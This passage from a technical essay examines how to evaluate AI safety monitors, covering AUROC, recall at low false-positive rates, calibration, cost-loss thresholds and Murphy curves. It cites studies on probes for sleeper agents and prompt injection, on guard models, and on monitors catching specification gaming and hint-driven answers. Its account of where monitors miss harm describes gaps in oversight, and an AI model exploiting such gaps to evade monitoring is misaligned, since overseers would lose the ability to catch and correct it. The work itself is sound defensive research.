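Gao found gaps of this kind in monitors that combine a probe with text features. One monitor for high-stakes requests had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of them at a threshold meant to keep false positives below 5%. Another, which predicts whether a model will refuse a request, had an AUROC of 0.935 and a recall of 72%. These thresholds include a safety margin, and the actual false-positive rates were 0.7% and 2.4%. Recall at exactly 5% would probably have been higher.

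A probe on an agent exposed to prompt injection had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of 38 harmful cases. Its threshold was so high that it flagged none of the 75 harmless cases either. The AUROC and the recall are also not directly comparable, because the AUROC is for single attempts at a task, while the recall is for cases with up to ten attempts each.

### The argument over AUROC

The online post *PSA* asks alignment researchers to report recall at false-positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and to draw the ROC curve with logarithmic axes. These axes give the range from 0.1% to 1% as much room as the range from 10% to 100%. The post responds to an Anthropic article on detecting sleeper agents, models trained to misbehave only when they see a trigger. Nearly all the article's classifiers had AUROCs between 97% and 99%, so AUROC barely distinguished them. The article's graphs zoomed in on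 false-positive rates below 5%, but readers could not read the recall at 0.1% from them.

The proposal comes from research on privacy attacks, which try to extract personal data from a system. An attack that reveals a secret about one person in 1,000 with certainty, and guesses about everyone else, has an AUROC barely above 0.5. An attack that does very slightly better than chance on everyone also has an AUROC barely above 0.5, but only the first is a serious threat. According to the post, published attacks became easier to compare once researchers started reporting recall at fixed, low false-positive rates.

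AUROC needs no threshold, which is an advantage when the people who will use the scores have different needs. The Met Office's *Relative operating characteristic (ROC)*, a guide to seasonal forecasts, points out that users differ in their sensitivity to an event and so would act at different probabilities. Similarly, a team publishing a new kind of probe doesn't know whether others will use it to block requests or as the first stage of a cascade.

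AUROC also doesn't depend on the base rate, because each comparison involves one harmful and one harmless case, however common either kind is. A common alternative, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), does change with the base rate. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) disputes the widespread belief that AUPRC is better when positive cases are rare, partly on the grounds that AUROC treats all false positives equally, whereas AUPRC does not. After a review of more than 1.5 million papers, done with the help of a language model, it concludes that this belief has led to many improper uses of AUPRC in fields such as healthcare.

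AUROC treats ranking errors equally wherever they occur, which is a drawback for a monitor. A harmless case takes up a reviewer's time if it ranks near the top, but not if it ranks in the middle, where nobody will look at it. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) bases the choice of measure on the kind of decision. It recommends AUROC when cases compete for a limited number of places and the cut-off is uncertain. When the number of places is known, as with a fixed review budget, it recommends precision or recall among the top-ranked cases. When each case can be decided separately and the threshold is uncertain, it recommends the Brier or logarithmic score.

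Developers who choose a monitor by AUROC can therefore choose the wrong one. Gao retrained the refusal monitor to maximise only the part of the area under the curve where the false-positive rate is below 10%. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the threshold for a 10% false-positive budget, recall rose from 78% to 81% and the false-positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. The same approach failed for a 5% budget, where recall dropped from 72% to 57%. Training a monitor for a specific range of false-positive rates doesn't guarantee better performance in that range, so developers still have to measure recall at the rate they intend to use.

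### Reasoning and the top of the ranking

Some guard models write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. This tends to make them more accurate, but Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, found that it can also reduce recall at low false-positive rates. Their team at Apple tested language models on nine safety benchmarks, with and without reasoning. These are the average results for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model:

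| | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.8% | 80.5% |
| AUROC | 0.882 | 0.879 |
| Recall at 1% false positives | 24.1% | 36.1% |
| Recall at 3% | 44.9% | 54.4% |
| Recall at 5% | 57.8% | 62.5% |
| Recall at 15% | 78.1% | 78.1% |

A developer choosing by accuracy or AUROC would slightly prefer the version with reasoning. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, that version misses 76% of the harm, compared with 64% for the version without reasoning. The gap was wider for a Llama model that the team had trained as a guard, whose recall at the same false-positive rate was 13.8% with reasoning and 40.0% without.

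The researchers looked for the cause by cutting the reasoning short after each token and measuring the probability of "unsafe" at that point. For one harmless prompt, it rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned its way to the wrong answer. The average over all false positives rose in the same way. When many harmless cases score as high as the most obvious harmful ones, a threshold high enough to avoid flagging them also misses most of the harmful cases.

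Averaging the scores from the two versions recovered much of the loss. For Qwen2.5-32B, it gave an accuracy of 82.2% and a recall of 33.0% at a 1% false positive rate.

Confidence that a model writes as a number did even worse. For QwQ-32B with its reasoning switched off, recall at a 1% false positive rate was 30.6% using token probabilities and 10.0% using written confidence. On five of the nine benchmarks, written confidence gave a recall of zero. The two kinds of score ranked most cases similarly, but models write only a few distinct numbers, so many cases tie at the top. In Hu's Safety-Flag tests, on other models, written confidence had a lower calibration error than token probabilities. Together, the two studies suggest that the better-calibrated score could be worse at catching harm under a strict limit on false positives.

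*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports an extreme case. The paper introduces ResponseGuard, a guard for models that handle both text and images. ResponseGuard computes a probability of harm in a single pass, without generating any text. Na compared it with a slightly larger guard that reasons first, and 99.8% of the reasoning guard's scores were at zero or one. That guard therefore resembles Monitor D, and a developer has hardly any room to adjust its threshold. When its false-positive rate was capped at 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall.

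ResponseGuard's scores had an expected calibration error of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%. Its error rate was 17.2% on all cases and 5.5% on the half it was most confident about. It classified replies with an F1 of 77.3%, against 76.6% for the reasoning guard, and took 0.07 seconds per verdict instead of 10. The reasoning guard had a higher F1 on prompts, 78.7% against 75.9%, mostly because of images.

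Na gives no figure for ResponseGuard's recall at a 1% budget. Intermediate scores make it possible to set a strict threshold, but neither they nor a low calibration error guarantee that many harmful cases will score above it. In a test where ResponseGuard checked each reply sentence by sentence as it appeared, it stopped 95% of harmful replies before they finished but also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones. Na chose the threshold for this test to stop harm early, so the result doesn't show how ResponseGuard would perform under a strict budget.

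### AutoMonitor-Bench: points without curves

A monitor that only answers yes or no gives a single point rather than a curve. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (January 2026) collected such points for 22 language models prompted to act as monitors, 12 proprietary and 10 open. Most were cheaper models, such as GPT-5 mini, and today's best models are much stronger.

The benchmark has 3,010 samples in 1,505 pairs, each containing a misbehaving and a benign response to the same task. Some pairs contain insecure and secure code for the same program. Others start from a maths question with a misleading hint, such as a user saying they are certain of a wrong answer. The misbehaving response adopts that answer, while the benign one rejects it. A third group covers specification gaming, in which a model exploits a loophole in how its work is assessed.

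A monitor that reacted only to the topic would do no better than chance on these pairs, because it would flag both halves of a pair or neither, and its recall would equal its false-positive rate. On the maths pairs, a monitor could still score well without detecting the hint's influence, by solving the problem itself and flagging the wrong answer.

Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two rates. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed little but raised moderately more false alarms, while Grok 4 Fast rarely flagged a benign response. We would expect this pattern if the models differ partly in strictness, and not only in how well they distinguish misbehaviour from benign responses. Strictness corresponds to a point on the curve of miss rate against false-alarm rate. If a monitor gave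 a score, a developer could change its strictness by moving the threshold.

When the prompt required the monitors to quote evidence for their verdicts, they missed fewer safety violations but raised far more false alarms. The benchmark's results can show that one monitor is better than another only if it makes fewer errors of one kind and no more of the other. Otherwise, an evaluator needs the monitors' scores to set both to the same false-positive rate before comparing them.

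Further training can improve real discrimination, but in this study the improvement was narrow. After training on examples of insecure code, a small Qwen model's miss rate on that kind of misbehaviour fell from 59% to zero, with only 3% false alarms, but it then missed 86% of specification gaming in code. After training on all 153,581 examples, it missed 70% of gaming, compared with 49% before any training. When trained on biased answers to questions, it missed little misbehaviour of any kind, but only because it flagged 64% to 93% of benign responses.

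### OpenAI's monitorability metric

Guan and colleagues at OpenAI use the name g-mean² for the product described earlier, recall times the share of harmless cases left unflagged:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = H\,(1-F)$$

They preferred g-mean² to F1. F1 changes with the base rate, so it mixes up how well a monitor detects misbehaviour with how often the agent misbehaves, as the blog post *CoT monitorability* (2026) explains. F1 can also reward indiscriminate flagging. If 90% of cases are harmful, a monitor that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.95 but a g-mean² of zero.

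Unlike AUROC, g-mean² measures performance at one threshold, but it has the same weakness at low false-positive rates. Monitor C scores 0.801 × 0.999 and Monitor D scores 1 × 0.80, both about 0.80. Cutting a false-positive rate from 1% to 0.01% raises the metric by only about 1%, even though precision may rise fiftyfold when harm is rare. The Peirce skill score has the same weakness.

Researchers in this area often set monitors to a chosen false-positive rate on ordinary traffic, but Guan and colleagues did not. They expect false positives to be rarer on ordinary traffic than in their tests. They also say that false positives from similar monitors have not been a big bottleneck in OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent, which is encouraging but anecdotal.

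In some of the tests, one half of the metric is missing or approximate. When the team checked whether a monitor could recognise the method behind a correct solution to a maths or physics problem, it had no sound way to define negative cases, so it set the share of correct negatives to 1. A monitor that always answered yes would therefore get full marks. A separate set of handmade negatives guards against this.

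Other tests measure whether a monitor can tell that a hint influenced an agent. Suppose the agent picks a certain answer 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint must account for at least 60 of every 85 such answers, or 71%, but nobody can tell which ones. A monitor that flags at least 71% of all these answers therefore gets the maximum recall score, even if some of its flags are on answers the hint did not cause. The team checked for superficial monitoring here too, using handmade examples in which the agent mentions a hint that did not affect its answer. The monitor rarely flagged these examples.

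### Good order, wrong probabilities

A high AUROC is evidence of discrimination, meaning that harmful cases tend to get higher scores than harmless ones. It doesn't show whether the scores are accurate as probabilities, because it depends only on their order. Monitor B, from the earlier example, has an AUROC of 0.89 with its original scores of 0.9 and 0.01. Recalibrating them to 0.4 and 0.002 doesn't change the AUROC, and neither would replacing them with 0.0002 and 0.0001.

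Meteorologists have long known about this limitation. *On the ROC Score of Probability Forecasts*, a study of seasonal climate forecasts, discusses how the score is insensitive to some kinds of bias. *On the ROC area of ensemble forecasts for rare events* (Ben Bouallègue and Richardson, 2021) treats discrimination and calibration as separate attributes of a forecast. In *Using Verification Metrics alongside the Forecast*, the European weather centre ECMWF points users to reliability diagrams as well as ROC curves.

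The full curve contains more information than the area under it. The slope of each segment shows how many times more often harmful cases receive those scores than harmless ones do. Multiplying the base-rate odds by the slope gives the correct odds of harm for those scores. For Monitor C's high score, the slope is 0.801 / 0.001, or 801, so at a base rate of one in 10,000 the correct probability is 7.4%. For Monitor D's high score, the slope is 5, so the correct probability at the same base rate is 0.05%. A developer can use the curve to recalibrate a monitor this way, but has to look at the scores themselves to find out whether it needs recalibrating.

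The ROC curve reveals one kind of miscalibration, which is scores in the wrong order. If the slope is steeper for one group of scores than for a higher group, the cases with the lower scores are riskier on average, so the scores can't all be right. An AUROC below 0.5 is the extreme version, as with the forecaster who gives a 90% chance of rain before every dry day. The curve doesn't reveal when scores are in the right order but all too high.

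AUROC does not depend on the base rate, which makes it easy to compare across test sets but also means it can miss inflated scores. If a developer calibrates a monitor on balanced data and deploys it where harm is rare, its scores will overestimate the probability of harm. AUROC will still be the same in both places as long as the scores within each class keep the same distribution.

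## When should a probability trigger action?

A road crew has to decide whether to spread grit before anyone knows whether ice will form. Gritting costs the same whether or not ice forms, but if the crew doesn't grit and the roads freeze, delays and accidents cost far more. Meteorologists have studied choices like this since Anders Ångström's work on weather warnings in 1922, and the standard description is called the cost-loss model.

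Let *C* be the cost of acting and *L* the loss that acting would prevent. If the probability of harm is *p*, acting costs *C* whatever happens, and not acting costs *pL* on average. Acting is therefore cheaper when *C* is less than *pL*, which means when

$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

The fraction on the right is the cost-loss ratio. Suppose a human review of a transcript costs 10 dollars and would prevent 10,000 dollars of damage if the transcript is harmful. The ratio is 0.001, so an overseer should review every transcript with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful. An overseer who reviewed only transcripts that were more likely than not to be harmful would accept up to 5,000 dollars of expected damage per transcript to save 10 dollars.

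*L* includes only the loss the action would prevent. If reviewers recognise half of the harmful transcripts they read, reviewing a harmful transcript prevents 5,000 dollars of damage on average, and the threshold doubles to 0.2%.

Richardson's *Predictability and economic value*, a guide from the European weather centre ECMWF, shows that the same rule works with costs measured on any scale that expresses how strongly a user prefers one outcome to another, not just in money. Users who dread a large loss, and don't care only about average costs, should act at a lower probability than *C*/*L*.

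Researchers often state the costs of the two mistakes instead. Acting on a harmless case wastes *C*, and ignoring a harmful one costs *L* − *C* more than acting would have. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, *C*/*L* is 1/11 and the threshold is 9.1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this reasoning to the release of a whole model. A regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay should allow the release only if the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1 to 100.

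The rule needs a calibrated probability. The example monitor in the discussion of rare harm gave unflagged cases a score of 0.092, which was correct on its balanced test set. If a developer applied a threshold of 0.001 to these scores in real traffic, reviewers would have to read every case. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives the same rule for AI agents that can hand a task to a human, and proves that a constant bias in the agent's probabilities raises the expected loss, with a larger bias raising it more.

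### Finding the costs

*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the ratio of the cost of a review to the cost of a mistake in content moderation. A language model labels each item, and a second model estimates the probability that the label is correct. The paper bases the cost of a review on the reviewer's time and hourly pay, and the cost of a mistake on the customers a company would lose. The ratio was about 0.64, so a review should be worth its cost only if the label has more than a 64% chance of being wrong.

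The team's formula for total cost gives a lower break-even point, 32%, because it double-counts the benefit of catching an error. It adds the full cost of a mistake for each error that gets through and also subtracts that cost for each error a reviewer catches. In the team's validation data, the best threshold was close to 50%. A developer who copies a cost formula should first check it against a single case.

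Other researchers limit false alarms instead of weighing the harms of different errors. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines false-alarm risk as the probability that a monitor raises an alarm at any point in a safe sequence. Limiting this risk keeps the number of false alarms manageable, but whether the alarms are worth acting on also depends on the base rate of unsafe sequences and how much harm a miss would cause.

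### Relative economic value

Relative economic value measures how much of the possible saving a forecast achieves. ECMWF published the measure in the technical memorandum *Skill and relative economic value of the ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System* (1998), and Richardson published a journal article with the same title in 2000.

The example monitor catches 90% of harmful cases and flags 1% of harmless ones. Suppose it screens a million cases, of which 100 are harmful, with the same costs of 10 dollars for a review and 10,000 dollars for a harm:

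| Strategy | Reviews | Harms not prevented | Total cost (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 0 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Review everything | 1,000,000 | 0 | 10,000,000 |
| Review the flagged cases | 10,089 | 10 | 200,890 |
| Review only the harmful cases | 100 | 0 | 1,000 |

Without a monitor, the cheapest strategy is to review nothing. Compared with that strategy, the monitor saves $799,110, and perfect knowledge would save $999,000. The monitor's relative value is the first saving divided by the second, or 0.80.

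For the general formula, write *a* for the cost-loss ratio, *b* for the base rate, *H* for recall and *F* for the false-positive rate, and measure all costs per case as a fraction of *L*. If *a* is larger than *b*, never acting is the best strategy without a monitor, and it costs *b*. Acting on flags costs *a* for every flagged case, plus 1 for every miss. Perfect knowledge costs *ab*. Relative value is therefore

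$$V = \frac{b - a\,[Hb + F(1-b)] - (1-H)\,b}{b - ab} = H - F\,\frac{1-b}{b}\,\frac{a}{1-a}$$

With the example monitor's numbers, this becomes

$$V = 0.9 - 99.99\,\frac{a}{1-a}$$

If *a* is smaller than *b*, harm is so costly that acting on every case is the best strategy without a monitor. The same steps then give

$$V = (1-F) - (1-H)\,\frac{b}{1-b}\,\frac{1-a}{a}$$

| Loss prevented, as a multiple of the cost of acting | Relative value |
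|---|---|
| 100 | −0.11 |
| 112 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.89 |
| 50,000 | 0.49 |
| 100,000 | −0.01 |

A case flagged by this monitor has a 0.89% chance of being harmful, so acting on a flag is justified only if the loss from harm is more than about 112 times the cost of acting. The break-even ratio of cost to loss is therefore the monitor's precision, 0.0089. About one unflagged case in 99,000 is harmful, so if the loss is more than about 99,000 times the cost, the overseer should act on unflagged cases too, and the monitor no longer adds value.

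A monitor's value is highest when the cost-loss ratio equals the base rate, where it equals *H* − *F*, the Peirce skill score. The monitor's score of 0.89 is therefore its value to an overseer whose losses are 10,000 times the cost of acting. For an overseer whose losses are only 100 times the cost, using the same monitor is worse than having none.

Richardson cites estimates of the cost-loss ratio for several users of weather forecasts, including 0.03 for raisin growers deciding whether to protect drying fruit, 0.01 to 0.12 for airlines deciding how much fuel to load, and 0.125 for road gritting. The example monitor would be useless at all of these ratios. When harm is as rare as one case in 10,000, a monitor like this is useful only if the response is a very small burden or the harm is very severe.

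This also explains why the example monitor's Brier skill score was only 0.008 after recalibration. Richardson shows that the Brier skill score equals the overall value of a forecast to a group of users whose cost-loss ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Fewer than 1% of such users would benefit from the monitor. ECMWF's forecasts of heavy rain, an event with a 2% base rate, had a Brier skill score of 0.06 but a maximum value of about 0.6.

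### The option of doing nothing

Relative value compares a monitor with the best strategy that doesn't use one. The comparison is needed because even the monitor with the lowest expected loss may not be worth using. Hu used the Safety-Flag error rates to calculate which moderator would have the lowest expected loss at different base rates and miss penalties. OLMo 2, which misses 54% of harmful items but raises few false alarms, had the lowest expected loss when 1% of messages were harmful, even if a miss was ten times as bad as a false alarm.

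If 10 of 1,000 messages are harmful, OLMo would raise about 97 false alarms and miss 5.4 harmful messages on average. With a penalty of 1 for each false alarm and 10 for each miss, its total penalty would be 151, compared with 100 for flagging nothing. Flagging nothing would have had a lower penalty than OLMo in every combination where OLMo beat the other moderators. A stricter threshold might make OLMo worth using, but finding it would require the model's scores as well as its labels.

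### Why scores are more useful than flags

A yes-or-no flag applies the same probability threshold to every user. Richardson's *Obtaining economic value from the EPS* describes a user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1 who relies on ECMWF's probability forecasts of unusual warmth. The forecasts give this user 40% of the value of perfect forecasts if the user acts whenever the probability is at least 10%, but no value if the user acts only when it is above 50%.

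*Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports a similar advantage in a test of an AI weather model. For unusually warm conditions one day ahead, a single yes-or-no forecast had value for cost-loss ratios from 0.06 to 0.56. Probabilities from an ensemble, a set of forecasts showing the range of possible weather, had value for ratios from 0.01 to 0.71.

The example monitor can illustrate this too. Suppose it sorts the same million cases into three groups instead of two:

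| Score | Cases | Harmful | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Medium | 9,989 | 40 | 0.4% |
| Low | 989,911 | 10 | 0.001% |

The high and medium groups together make up the 10,089 flagged cases. If a review costs 10 dollars, an overseer should still review all of them. But if the response is to pause an agent's work, at a cost of 1,000 dollars each time, pausing in every flagged case would cost about 10 million dollars and prevent 900,000 dollars of damage. Pausing only in the high group would cost 100,000 dollars and prevent 500,000 dollars of damage, for a relative value of 0.44.

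### Keeping the costs out of the score

The consequences of errors should change the threshold for action, not the probability. *Forecast verification* notes that deliberately overforecasting a rare event, such as fog at an airport, can be justified when a miss would have very serious consequences. A forecaster who can only say yes or no has to account for those consequences this way, but one who gives probabilities can report their actual estimate, say 10%, and let the airport choose a low threshold.

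A prompted monitor may not keep its probability estimate separate from the threshold for acting on it. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, asked four language models to review proposed code changes, half of which had failed automated tests. Each model gave a probability of failure and decided whether to accept the change. One version of the prompt weighted both kinds of mistake equally. The other weighted accepting a failing change ten times as heavily as rejecting a good one, and stated the resulting threshold of about 0.091. The code and all other evidence were the same in both versions.

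The reported probabilities differed by 14 to 17 percentage points on average between the two prompts. Most of this may have been ordinary variation, because the difference was only 2 to 7 points larger than between repeated runs of the same prompt. For DeepSeek's model, the excess could be due to chance. The effect on decisions was clearer. The table gives the average loss for a pair of changes, one good and one failing, when accepting the failing one counts as a loss of 10 and rejecting the good one as a loss of 1. Rejecting both would give a loss of 1.

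| Reviewer | Model's own decisions | Threshold applied to probabilities from the 10-to-1 prompt | Same threshold applied to probabilities from the equal-cost prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.55 | 2.40 | 1.13 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.37 | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 2.48 | 2.44 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.74 | 3.53 | 1.08 |

GPT-5.5 could reach a penalty of 3.74 only by accepting more than a quarter of the failing changes, even though the prompt warned that these mistakes carried a high penalty. Mistral's model gave the threshold itself as its probability in 37 of 80 cases where a separate monitor had raised no warning, but never in the matching cases with the other prompt.

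Even the probabilities from the equal-cost prompt did no better than rejecting everything, so none of the reviewers was good enough to approve code at these costs. Still, the results support asking a monitor for a probability without mentioning costs, then applying the threshold in ordinary code. A developer can then change the threshold without verifying the probabilities again.

### Murphy curves

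Relative value depends on the cost-loss ratio, which developers may not know precisely. A Murphy curve shows how a monitor performs at every possible ratio. The name, after Allan Murphy, comes from *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015), though machine-learning researchers had proposed the same plot in 2011 as the "Brier curve".

For each cost-loss ratio θ, imagine that the overseer acts on every case with a score above θ. The height of the curve is

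$$S_\theta = 2\theta \times (\text{share of cases that are false alarms}) + 2(1-\theta) \times (\text{share of cases that are misses})$$

The weights are proportional to the penalties for the two mistakes in the cost-loss model, *C* and *L* − *C*. The factor of 2 makes the area under the curve equal to the Brier score. At θ = 0.5, the curve's height is the share of cases the monitor gets wrong.

Monitors A and B from the earlier example show what the curve adds. Monitor A gives every transcript the base rate of 0.01, and Monitor B gives 0.9 to a small group in which 40% are harmful. These are the heights of their curves:

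| Cost-loss ratio θ | Monitor A | Monitor B | Monitor B, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0041 |
| 0.05 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.2 | 0.016 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.010 |
| 0.8 | 0.004 | 0.020 | 0.004 |

Monitor B had the worse Brier score, but the curves show it doing worse than Monitor A only at ratios between 0.4 and 0.9. At those ratios, the overseer acts on transcripts that Monitor B scores at 0.9, even though their real chance of being harmful is too low to justify acting. Monitor B is better at ratios between 0.01 and 0.4, and most overseers who worry about serious harm would have ratios in that range or below it. After recalibration, Monitor B is at least as good as Monitor A at every ratio.

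A monitor whose curve is never above another's is at least as good for every overseer and under every proper score. If the curves cross, the choice depends on costs, and different proper scores can rank the monitors differently. The Brier score weights all ratios equally, while the logarithmic score gives more weight to ratios near 0 and 1, which is why it ranked Monitor B higher.

A developer who knows only a plausible range of ratios can average the curve over that range. Between 0.01 and 0.1, the average is 0.0189 for Monitor A and 0.0051 for Monitor B. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* gives a quick way to compute such averages and applies it to models that predict breast cancer. Guidelines for preventive treatment recommend thresholds between 1.66% and 3%. Of the four models compared, the one trained specifically for decisions near 2% had the worst Brier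 score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the others, but the lowest average loss within the recommended range.

### Three plots together

A Murphy curve can show that a monitor performs badly without showing why. Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore recommend presenting it with a reliability curve, which shows calibration, and an ROC curve, which shows discrimination. They call the three plots a triptych.

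One study compared forecasts of solar flares, including a class of strong flares that occurred on 3.5% of the 431 days tested. The MCSTAT forecast had a good ROC curve, but flares were consistently rarer than it predicted, a fault that recalibration could fix. Recalibration wouldn't help the ASSA forecast, which discriminated poorly. The forecast from the Japanese institute NICT used only probabilities of 0 and 1. It had by far the best Brier score and the lowest Murphy curve at most thresholds, but an infinite logarithmic score. The rankings are uncertain because the test period included only about 15 days with strong flares.

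If two forecasts are both calibrated, their Murphy curves cross as many times as their ROC curves do. So if one calibrated monitor's ROC curve is above another's at every false-positive rate, and the other is also calibrated, the first is the better choice at every cost-loss ratio.

For rare harms, Murphy curves need a logarithmic axis, as ROC curves do. At a base rate of one in 10,000, the only part of the curve that matters to users of the example monitor lies at cost-loss ratios below 0.01.

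### Is a good ranking enough?

Many reviewers don't need probabilities, because they sort the day's cases by score and read from the top until they run out of time. Recalibration keeps the cases in the same order, so it seems to make no difference.

With one monitor and a fixed number of reviews, ranking the cases is enough to decide which ones to review. If reviewers can read 100 cases, they should read the 100 highest-scoring ones, whether the monitor gives them 0.99 or 0.02. *A Consequentialist Critique* adds the condition that more than 100 cases must deserve a review. If only 30 do, reviewers waste their time on the other 70, and the ranking doesn't show where to stop.

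#### Setting the budget

The developer has to decide how many cases to review. In the three-group example, the first 100 reviews find 50 harmful cases. The next 9,989 find another 40, at about $2,500 per harmful case found. Those extra reviews are worth paying for if each harm would cost $10,000, but not if it would cost $1,000. To decide, the developer needs to know that cases in the medium group have a 0.4% chance of being harmful. Ranking the groups isn't enough, because the ranking would be the same if that chance were 4% or 0.04%.

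A developer could instead find a good cut-off by testing different values on labelled cases. This avoids calibrating the whole range of scores, but the developer still has to learn how often cases near the cut-off are harmful. *A Consequentialist Critique* cites a proof that choosing the best cut-off for a miscalibrated model amounts to recalibrating it.

#### Choosing between blocking and review

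Suppose an automatic block prevents all the damage but costs 200 dollars in lost work if the case is harmless. A review costs 10 dollars, and reviewers recognise nine in ten harmful cases. If a harm costs 10,000 dollars, the expected costs are:

| Probability of harm | Allow | Review | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.10 dollars | 10 dollars | 200 dollars |
| 0.4% | 40 dollars | 14 dollars | 199 dollars |
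| 50% | 5,000 dollars | 510 dollars | 100 dollars |

The best response is to allow a case if its probability of harm is below 0.11%, block it if the probability is above 16%, and review it in between. If the true probability of harm for the top group were 5% instead of 50%, reviewing a case would cost 60 dollars on average and blocking it would cost 190. The developer should then review the group's cases instead of blocking them, even though the group would still rank highest.

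#### Combining monitors

Scores from different monitors may not be comparable. Suppose a score of 0.9 from a cyberattack monitor corresponds to a 2% chance of harm, and a score of 0.6 from a biological weapons monitor corresponds to a 20% chance. Sorting by raw score would put the cyberattack case first, although it is less likely to be harmful. The developer should convert both scores to probabilities, then multiply each by the loss that a review would prevent, because a small chance of a catastrophe can matter more than a large chance of a minor breach.

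When two monitors assess the same case, the developer can use labelled examples to learn how much weight to give each. Kudum and colleagues used logistic regression on the log odds to combine each code reviewer's score with a separate monitor's score. When both kinds of mistake were weighted equally, this lowered the average loss per pair of changes by 0.073 compared with using the reviewer's calibrated score alone. The monitor was more accurate than three of the four reviewers, so most of the benefit came from replacing weak scores with a stronger one. For GPT-5.5, the best reviewer, the gain in accuracy was small and uncertain.

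#### Estimating the total

If the scores are calibrated, their sum is the expected number of harmful cases. For the three groups, this gives 50 + 40 + 10 = 100, including the harmful cases in the low group, which reviewers never read.

The sum is sensitive to small errors in the lowest scores. If the monitor gave the low group a probability of 0.01% instead of 0.001%, the estimated total would rise from 100 to 189. The ranking would stay the same, and with the costs above, the developer would still allow every case in that group. For the sum to be accurate, the average score has to match the base rate, but the scores don't have to be right at every level.

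A total is useful because individually acceptable risks add up. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a guardrail that withholds risky outputs, with one threshold for the risk of each output and another for the risk that remains over the whole deployment. In the example, each case in the low group is far too unlikely to be harmful to justify a review, but together these cases account for a tenth of all the harm.

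### What each decision requires

| Decision | What the overseer needs to know |
|---|---|
| Which cases to read, with one monitor and a fixed number of reviews | The order of the scores, tested by precision or recall among the top-ranked cases |
| How many reviews to pay for | The probability of harm near the cut-off, and the cost-loss ratio of a review |
| Whether to act on a monitor's flags | Precision at the real base rate, and the cost-loss ratio |
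| Whether to leave unflagged cases alone | The share of unflagged cases that are harmful, and the cost-loss ratio |
| Whether to allow, review or block a case | A calibrated probability, and the costs and benefits of each response |
| Which monitor to use, if the costs are known | Relative value at that cost-loss ratio and the real base rate |
| Which monitor to use, if the costs are uncertain | Murphy curves over the plausible range of cost-loss ratios |
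| Whether to recalibrate a monitor or replace it | Calibration and discrimination, measured separately |
| How to merge cases from several monitors into one queue | Calibrated probabilities from each monitor, and the loss a review would prevent |
| How many harmful cases there are in total | Scores whose average matches the base rate, including the scores of unflagged cases |

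## How much labelled evidence does verification need?

An overseer can measure a monitor's recall, precision or calibration only on cases with known labels, and labelled harmful cases are scarce. Tests of monitors sometimes contain just a few dozen of them. Suppose a monitor catches all 37 harmful cases in a test. Its measured recall is 100%, but a monitor that misses nearly 8% of harmful cases would catch all 37 about one time in twenty. By the usual 95% standard, the test can't rule out a miss rate that high.

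If a monitor misses none of *n* harmful cases, the highest miss rate that the test leaves open is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The last column of this table shows how much random traffic a developer would have to label to find that many harmful cases, if one case in 10,000 is harmful:

| Harmful cases, none missed | Highest plausible miss rate | Cases to label |
|---|---|---|
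| 37 | 7.8% | 370,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 1 million |
| 300 | 1.0% | 3 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 30 million |

Developers can avoid this cost by writing test attacks themselves, but recall on those attacks may differ from recall on real ones.

The rule also applies to false positives. At the same base rate, the example monitor from the discussion of rare harm would have to flag no more than one in 11,000 harmless cases for at least half of its flags to be correct. To show that it meets this limit, a developer would need about 33,000 harmless cases with no false flags.

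If a monitor catches 170 of 187 harmful cases, its measured recall is 91%, and the Wilson interval, a standard 95% range for a proportion, runs from roughly 86% to 94%. The miss rate could therefore be as low as 6% or as high as 14%, and the higher rate would let through more than twice as many harmful cases. The interval assumes that the cases are independent. If the 187 cases are variations on 20 attacks, and the monitor tends to catch or miss all the variations of an attack together, the test provides little more evidence than 20 independent cases would. Catching 18 of 20 gives a range of 70% to 97%.

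Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, tested the safeguards of Ash, a mental health chatbot, on real conversations. Clinicians read 600 random conversations and found signs of suicide risk or self-harm in six. A language model acting as a monitor had flagged all six, so its recall was 100%, with a confidence interval of 54% to 100%. Ash had also given crisis resources in all six, so *Beyond Simulations* puts an upper limit of 0.5% (3/600) on the rate of failures to give them. That limit is a share of all conversations, but only about 1% of them involved such a risk, so a failure rate of 0.5% would mean that Ash failed in about half of those.

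### When only flagged cases get labels

Reviewers usually read only the cases that a monitor flags, so they can estimate its precision but not its recall. Recall calculated from those cases alone would always be 100%. Medical researchers call this problem verification bias.

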